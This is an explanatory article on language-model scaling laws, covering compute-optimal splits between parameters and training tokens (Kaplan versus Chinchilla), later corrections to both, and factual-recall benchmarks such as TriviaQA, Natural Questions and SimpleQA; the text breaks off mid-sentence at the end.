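# Model size, training tokens and factual knowledge in language models

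## Parameters, tokens, compute and factual recall

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns grammar, some ability to reason, and many facts, such as capitals, birth dates and who directed which film. The cost of training grows with the number of arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Since 2020, researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that estimate which split between model size and text gives the best predictions. They disagree about whether the same split is also best for remembering facts.

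### Predicting the next token

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. During training, the penalty at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

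Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into probabilities. After each batch of text, it changes them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that batch. The loss gives facts no extra weight. In the sentence "The director of *It Happened One Night* was Frank Capra", only the last two words depend much on knowing the fact, and their tokens count the same as any others.

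### What training costs

The two most important counts are the number of parameters, N, or model size, and the number of training tokens, D. If the model trains on a document twice, that document's tokens count twice.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out the cost per token. To produce a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. That makes 6N operations per token, and for the whole of training

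C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The estimate leaves out a part of the work that grows with the length of text the model considers at once, which is small in large models.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that DeepMind designed to use the same compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³. DeepMind put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so the rule's estimate for Gopher is about an eighth too low, which is close enough for most purposes.

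Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute, but Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it near Chinchilla's ratio. Training on more tokens per parameter than that is called overtraining. It is often deliberate, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

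### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) writes as y = axᵇ. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by the same amount wherever you start. On ordinary axes, the curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, it is a straight line with slope b.

The slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with plenty of data, loss falls with model size to the power 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the parameters multiplies it by about 0.84. To halve the loss through size alone would take a model some 9,000 times larger, if the line held that far. It cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues built this into their formula:

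L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The next term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

The formula also shows why there is a best split of compute between parameters and tokens. At fixed compute, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens, so the parameter term shrinks while the data term grows. Plotting loss against model size for models trained with the same compute gives a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve, whose lowest point is the compute-optimal size.

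### How much room a fact takes

Loss combines factual knowledge with everything else a model learns, so researchers need a way to count facts to study them separately. They usually count triples of subject, attribute and value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that many questions in tests of world knowledge break down into such triples.

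Triples hold different amounts of information, which is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the example of a university's founding year. If you know only that the university was founded between about 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, because 9 bits can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 options.

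Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many values each attribute could take. The costs follow directly:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Working city | fixed by employer | 0 |

Storing the facts about one person takes about 47 bits, not counting the name. The working city adds no bits because a model that knows where each company has its headquarters can derive it from the employer. Real people are more likely to be born in large cities than in small ones, and any such regularity reduces the number of bits needed. But much of what quizzes ask about, like the exact year something was founded, cannot be derived from other facts.

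Knowledge capacity is the maximum amount of factual information a model can store, measured in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated it at about 2, so storing the facts about each invented person in their training data would take the capacity of about 23 parameters.

Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in training. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the training text, in any wording. One pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times. In one of their datasets, each biography appeared in 40 versions, so 1,000 exposures took only 25 passes. A rare fact, one that few documents state, may get only a handful of exposures in all of training. The token count D does not show how many exposures each fact gets. A developer can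 double D by adding new documents, which bring new facts, or by repeating the old ones, which doubles the exposures to facts already there.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so its parameter count N is a single number. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In these, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a layer with 128 experts, four of which process each token. Other tokens go to other experts, so a batch of text may use all 128.

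A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. The model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active. Training compute depends on the active count, so training this model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, against 8.4 × 10²² for a dense model with 14 billion parameters. Tokens per parameter usually refers to active parameters too, as it does in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026). Factual recall may depend more on the total, since a parameter could hold information that the model doesn't use for most tokens. If so, a model could store more facts without much more computation.

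### Testing recall without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for the test that most of this research uses. The model gets only a question, so its answer has to come from its parameters. Factual recall here means answering in this way.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer took their questions from datasets built for another purpose and left out the accompanying documents. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) paired about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites with documents, as a test of reading. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) used real Google searches of eight words or more, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia (in this case, jet-black).

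*NanoKnow* (2026) reports results for a family of small models with and without a passage containing the answer. Without the passage (closed-book), accuracy rose with model size. Every model did much better with the passage, and the relative gain was on average smaller for larger models.

The 2020 experiments counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference after light clean-up. When the researchers reviewed 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong, they found that only 62% were actually wrong. In the rest, the wording differed, the answer key was incomplete, or the question had no definite answer without more context. Answer keys can also become outdated. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li cite a TriviaQA fact that names Sudan as Africa's largest country, which stopped being true when South Sudan became independent in 2011.

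Both datasets are now too easy to separate the best models, but they are still useful for the small models used in scaling experiments. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions for stronger models. Each question has one answer that should not change over time. A typical one asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Questions were included only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

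SimpleQA also counts declined questions separately from wrong answers. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35%, but it was right more often than GPT-4o on the questions it attempted. The percentage of all questions a model gets right therefore depends on both what it can recall and how willing it is to guess.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions after finding wrong labels and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. By their count, only 3.7% of the remaining questions require any reasoning, so the set tests almost only recall. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. On these, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and the cheaper GPT-5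 mini 16.0%. On a separate set of questions where the models could search, they scored 77.7% and 67.9%. The gap between the models was about 40 points without search and about 10 with it, though the two gaps are not strictly comparable because the questions differ.

MMLU, perhaps the best-known test of general ability in language models, is a poor measure of factual recall. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they say test both world knowledge and problem solving. Some questions mainly test recall, such as one in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that asks for the name of a logical fallacy. Others need almost no factual knowledge, such as one that asks how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. A model can raise its score by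 getting better at either kind. Each question also offers four answers, so a model can score 25% by guessing and only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it.

### Does recall move with loss?

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss on general text as effectively a weighted combination of everything the model should learn. This average can fall even when one of its components does not improve. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) likewise notes that scaling laws describe average loss, not how much a model can memorise. Average loss therefore does not show whether factual recall improves in step with it as compute grows, or whether it still does when a fixed amount of compute is divided differently between N and D.

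Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on nearly five times as many tokens. It had lower loss and answered more Natural Questions correctly without documents, scoring 35.5% against Gopher's 28.2% when each model was given 64 worked examples. This comparison shows that Chinchilla was closer than Gopher to the best split between parameters and tokens for factual recall, but two models are not enough to locate that split.

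Researchers have proposed four accounts of what holds recall back, and more than one could be partly right:

- Recall is one part of general capability, so whatever lowers the loss will improve it too.
- Parameters are the limit, because facts that cannot be derived from anything else take up room and each parameter holds only so many bits.
- Repetition is the limit, because a model of any given size needs to meet a fact often enough during training to retain it.
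- Access is the limit: Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the leading models already store nearly all the facts in their test but often cannot produce them when asked.

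## How the compute-optimal ratio was established

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used estimate of how to divide training compute between parameters and tokens. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran similar experiments with larger models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's estimate has held up much better, and in 2024 two groups showed why OpenAI's was so different.

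### OpenAI's estimate

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all language models, in sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, each of which updated the parameters once after a batch of text. A batch held about 524,000 tokens, so a full run covered about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset.

The researchers tracked the loss during each training run and calculated the compute used at each point. This gave them a curve of loss against compute for each model, so they did not need a separate experiment for each compute budget. Small models have lower loss at first because they process more text with the same compute, but then their curves flatten and larger models reach a lower loss. The best model size for a given budget is the one with the lowest loss at that budget.

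Read directly off these curves, the best size grew as C^0.88. But the runs all used the same large batches, which are wasteful early in training, when a smaller sample of text would already show which way to adjust the parameters. After correcting for this, the researchers arrived at

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to N × D. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger and trained on only 6.5 times as many tokens.

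The reasoning behind this was that large models learn more from each token. A large model reaches a given loss in fewer steps than a small one, so training a very large model and stopping early can use less compute. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and estimated that the best stopping point is about 10% above the loss the model would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this takes 2.7 times as many parameters but reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

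A second method, fitting a formula for loss in terms of model size and training steps and then minimizing it at fixed compute, gave an exponent of 0.71, close to the 0.73 from the curves. The agreement was weaker support than it looked, because both numbers came from the same runs and any fault in those runs would affect both.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. One law gave the loss expected from a given amount of compute, and another gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. Because the recommended amount of text grew so slowly with compute, the two predictions would eventually contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, used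 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which is within that range.

### Large models and 300 billion tokens

OpenAI's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest dense models of the time, and most of them had trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size:

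| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on slightly less text.

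Developers did not follow the law exactly, though. For Gopher's compute, OpenAI's formula gives between 500 and 800 billion parameters, depending on how one treats batch size, and only 120 to 200 billion tokens. Gopher was smaller than that and was trained on more text. Developers did follow the general direction of the 2020 paper, putting extra compute into parameters and leaving the amount of text roughly where it was.

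### Three estimates from 400 models

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They paid particular attention to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero over the first steps (warmup), then lower it gradually until the end of the run (decay). Much of the improvement in loss comes late in the decay. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule therefore has a higher loss than the same model trained on the same number of tokens with a schedule that ends there.

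The researchers estimated the best split of compute (C) between model size (N) and training tokens (D) in three ways. One refined OpenAI's approach, using the lower envelope of many training curves. They trained each model size four times, with decay schedules that differed in length by up to a factor of 16. Then, at 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and token count. These lowest-loss points all came from the last 15% of a run, so half-finished runs did not distort the result. The best N and the best D both grew as C^0.50. As a check, the researchers trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, and the one of the size they recommended did clearly better than the one of the size predicted by OpenAI's law.

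The IsoFLOP method compares only finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses to find the model size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best token count as C^0.51, where C is compute. They repeated this on two other datasets, one of web text and one of computer code, and again found that model size and token count should grow in about equal proportion.

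Finally, they fitted the five constants in the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of experiments, using a method that gives little weight to outliers. They then calculated the best split from the formula.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
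| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The small differences among DeepMind's exponents matter when extrapolating to much larger budgets. If the exponents for parameters and tokens are both 0.50, the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. If they are 0.46 and 0.54, the ratio rises with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the optimal model size grew a little more slowly at their highest budgets. Their fitting procedure treated many of the low-compute runs as outliers, so the formula mostly reflects the high-compute runs and gives smaller optimal model sizes.

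### Deriving the best split from the formula

Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Putting that into the formula leaves the loss as a function of model size alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of the curve, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from having fewer tokens. Setting the derivative to zero expresses this as

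αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for model size is β/(α + β), where β describes how quickly extra text reduces the loss. When β is large, the data term soon becomes small, so more text helps little and more of any extra compute should go into parameters. If α and β are equal, the exponents for model size and data are both one half. DeepMind's fit gave α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, and the unrounded values give a model-size exponent of about 0.46.

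### The best split for Gopher's compute

Dividing Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ operations by 6 gives N × D = 9.6 × 10²². With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so

20N² = 9.6 × 10²²

N ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰, or 69 billion parameters

D ≈ 1.4 × 10¹², or 1.4 trillion tokens

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the envelope method, which gave about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens for 1 trillion parameters. For Gopher's compute budget, it gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. It projected that a model of Gopher's size should be trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take 17 times Gopher's compute, and that a trillion-parameter model would take 221 times Gopher's compute.

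The fitted formula gave a noticeably different answer of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. That leaves enough compute for about 2.4 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 per parameter, about three times the 20-to-1 ratio that the same paper established.

The formula also shows how much this difference matters. The table uses the constants that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* lists for DeepMind's fit, including an irreducible loss E of 1.693.

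| Split | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited text | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens (Gopher) | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

Gopher was clearly trained on too little text. Dividing its compute between parameters and tokens as Chinchilla did lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05, but shrinking the model further, to 40 billion parameters, lowers it by only another 0.002. The U-shaped loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so the exact minimum is hard to locate, but a developer loses little by missing it. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found, with their own formula, that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same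 loss.

### Testing the prediction with Chinchilla

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the prediction at full scale. The team chose 70 billion parameters, near the top of the range its methods had given, based on the amount of available text and how efficiently the model would run. The prediction extrapolated far beyond the IsoFLOP experiments, whose largest compute budget was about 1/190 of Gopher's.

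Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla and Gopher on the Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources. Chinchilla predicted the text better in every part of the collection. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The researchers were cautious about these results because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text, which made it more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

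They therefore gave more weight to tests where such leakage was less of a concern. On MMLU, with five worked examples before each question, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did better on closed-book questions, and averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests. The few BIG-bench tasks where Gopher did better included mathematical induction and logical arguments. The extra text may have helped less with formal reasoning than with other subjects, though so few tasks are weak evidence.

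Besides splitting its compute differently from Gopher, Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), which DeepMind found gave lower loss, and a slightly different tokeniser and mix of training text. Some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from these changes. The comparison also tested only one new split, so it showed that Gopher was much too large for its compute, but not whether 70 billion parameters was better than 40 or 100 billion.

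The practical benefits were larger than the difference in loss suggests. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, so it needed about a quarter of the memory and computation to run.

### Why the two estimates differed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main cause was OpenAI's use of one learning-rate schedule for nearly every run. The schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, so the rate had only begun to fall when a model had seen 10 billion. The model's loss at that point was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. In their view, this made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was, which pushed OpenAI's estimate towards larger models. They also noted that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

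Kaplan and colleagues tested different learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the schedule hardly mattered as long as it included a warmup and a final decay. But their estimate of the best split of compute between model size and training tokens relied on unfinished runs, and the test had compared only finished ones. They acknowledged that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate and that they had not tried this.

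DeepMind had shown that the wrong schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. Two groups tested this in 2024, and both found that the schedule explained very little of the gap.

#### Parameters left out of the count

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are called embedding parameters. DeepMind included them in N, but OpenAI left them out because the loss then followed a cleaner line across models with different numbers of layers.

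Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count makes little difference for a large model. One with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, roughly the top of OpenAI's range, has about 1.5 billion parameters outside the table and 80 million in it. But for the smallest model in the study, which has a single layer of width 8, OpenAI's formula gives 768 parameters and leaves out about 400,000 in the table.

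Pearce and Song fitted a simple relationship to DeepMind's models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is OpenAI's count. At about 10 million parameters on OpenAI's count, half the model is in the table. Well below that, nearly all of it is, and making N ten times larger only slightly more than doubles the true size. Modest growth in the whole model therefore looks like very fast growth in the part OpenAI measured.

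To see how much this mattered, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes, then measured parameters and compute in OpenAI's way. The best model size grew as C^0.74, almost exactly OpenAI's result, even though the formula's true exponent is 0.46. With a later refit of DeepMind's constants, the measured exponent was 0.78.

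They also trained five very small real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. To test DeepMind's explanation, they trained each size with six schedules of different lengths. This raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas it would have had to fall to explain OpenAI's higher figure.

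#### Correcting the experiment one step at a time

Porian and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then changed one feature after another. These are their results on one of two datasets, with the best model size each version predicts for Chinchilla's compute:

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for N | Predicted best size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | about 3 trillion |
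| Adding the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's models it reused the embedding table, so leaving the embeddings out of N also left the output layer out of the compute estimate. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no compute, but the output layer multiplies by the whole table for every token it processes. Porian and colleagues found that omitting this layer made the compute estimate about 10% too low for their larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest.

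The warmup caused a separate problem. OpenAI raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps of every run, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, that was about as much text as the whole run should have had, or more, so they had to train for longer than was ideal to get past the warmup. This inflated the best token count at low budgets, which made it seem to grow slowly with compute and made the best model size seem to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for one token per parameter.

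They then matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the change DeepMind had thought essential, but this lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The effect was small because the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion tokens, over which OpenAI's schedule lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

The remaining gap came mostly from batch size. With 524,000 tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still got an exponent of 0.497. The best ratio in these runs was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter at every budget.

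OpenAI had already corrected for the batch-size problem, which lowered its exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned batch sizes but restored the long warmup and again left out the output layer's compute, they got 0.717. These two faults can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between DeepMind's 0.50 and OpenAI's published 0.73.

The two 2024 papers agree about the missing parameters and the minor role of decay, but Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem, so Porian and colleagues' explanation is fuller. Porian and colleagues started from OpenAI's uncorrected result and used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's small experiment. Their runs were still far smaller than DeepMind's, and decay lowered the loss more as compute grew, so schedules could matter more in larger experiments. OpenAI's experiments, however, were about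 the same size as theirs.

### Whether it was a bug

The disagreement drew new attention in 2026. In June, Weng (2026) reviewed both sets of results in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, with a separate section on how tricky scaling laws are to fit in practice. In July, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising large models at OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly" that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, shared the post and added that the bug had probably led the industry to waste huge amounts of compute on models that were too large and undertrained.

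The story spread widely in China through 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose headline announces OpenAI's downfall and a vast waste of compute. According to the article, the fault was that every model had the same fixed budget of about 130 billion tokens and a learning rate that fell towards zero. The article says this made the loss level off at the end of each run, which led OpenAI's researchers to think more text would not help.

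Porian and colleagues' experiments do not support that explanation. The runs that determined OpenAI's exponent stopped long before the learning rate had fallen much, and correcting the decay barely changed the result. 新智元 also reports that Weng discusses a difference in how the two groups counted parameters as the leading explanation in later research.

*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a reply to the Chinese coverage, argues that there was no scandal. It notes that Almeida admits missing the problem too and asks only for a corrective note on the original paper. It adds that the 2024 papers describe their work as "reconciling" and "resolving" the results.

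Nothing in the 2024 papers suggests that a bug made Kaplan and colleagues' code do something they did not intend. They said openly that they were leaving out the embedding parameters, and explained why. Their table of costs lists the output layer's operations, but they left these out of the total. They also published their warmup length and batch size, and others could find the problem partly because of this openness.

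But "calibration", the word *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* uses, is too mild. A careful reader could have seen in 2020 that something was wrong, because one of OpenAI's own charts showed that, at many compute budgets, the best number of steps was close to or below the length of the warmup. That counts against the reply's claim that any team running the study under the conditions of 2020 would have got the same curve. The mistakes also changed the OpenAI paper's main practical advice, which was to put most extra compute into parameters. "Methodological error" is fairer than either word, and Almeida's request for a note on the paper is reasonable.

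Gopher and similar models used more training compute than they needed, though the excess was smaller than the headlines suggest. According to DeepMind's formula, a better split between model size and training tokens could have reached Gopher's loss with about a third of its compute, or about half according to the later refit. Training these models therefore took two or three times as much compute as necessary. They were also several times larger than necessary, so running them took more compute too.

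In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found a bug in the program that fitted the formula in DeepMind's paper. The program averaged the errors when it should have added them up, which made it stop too early.

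## How firm the ratio is, and why most models depart from it

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well as an estimate of the compute-optimal split. Most developers now train on far more tokens per parameter because they also care about what a model costs to run. A growing shortage of text may lead them to use fewer.

### The corrected formula

Only one of DeepMind's three methods, the fitted formula, clearly disagreed with the 20-to-1 ratio, giving nearly 60 tokens per parameter for Gopher's compute. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and refitted the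 formula to the other 240.

| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |

One of the lead authors of DeepMind's paper later confirmed the bug that made its program stop early. The bug also explains why the paper reported such a precise exponent for model size, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had fewer than 500. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

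Putting the corrected constants into the equations for the best split gives, for Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ operations,

G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.1196

N ≈ 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion parameters

D ≈ (9.6 × 10²²) / (7.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens

or 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes 20 as a figure that comes from real training runs and not cleanly from the fitted constants. That is true only of the constants DeepMind published.

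The refit uses DeepMind's own runs, so it removes a contradiction without adding new evidence. Independent support comes from Porian and colleagues, who found a best ratio of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter in their tuned runs. How the best ratio changes with compute is less certain than the ratio itself. The exponent for model size has a standard error of about 0.018, and within two standard errors, a thousandfold increase in compute could do anything from halving the best ratio to raising it by about 40%.

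### Errors in the parameter counts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper do not match the architectures listed beside them. A standard formula based on the number and width of the layers gives sizes that differ from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. An adjusted formula that counts more attention parameters reproduces 44 of the 50 published sizes. The researchers refitted the scaling law with each of the three sets of sizes, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with each.

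They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor moved the best ratio up or down but kept it constant across compute budgets. Random errors mostly added uncertainty. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a larger effect. Shifts of up to 40 million, about the size of DeepMind's smallest model, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, that corresponds to exponents for model size from about 0.65 down to 0.43. With an exponent of 0.65, the best ratio would fall steeply as compute grows, and with 0.43 it would climb.

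Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the 20-to-1 ratio, which is reasonable for the discrepancies they found in DeepMind's paper. But the estimate is sensitive to a mistake that researchers have made. OpenAI left the embedding table out of its parameter counts, which is similar to subtracting a fixed number from every model's count. The tests also reuse DeepMind's runs, so they cannot show whether the ratio would change with different text or better tuning.

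### The range of ratios in the experiments

A scaling law also depends on which combinations of N and D the researchers try. If every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, k, then size and text always rise together and the results cannot separate their effects. With D = kN and equal exponents, the formula shrinks to

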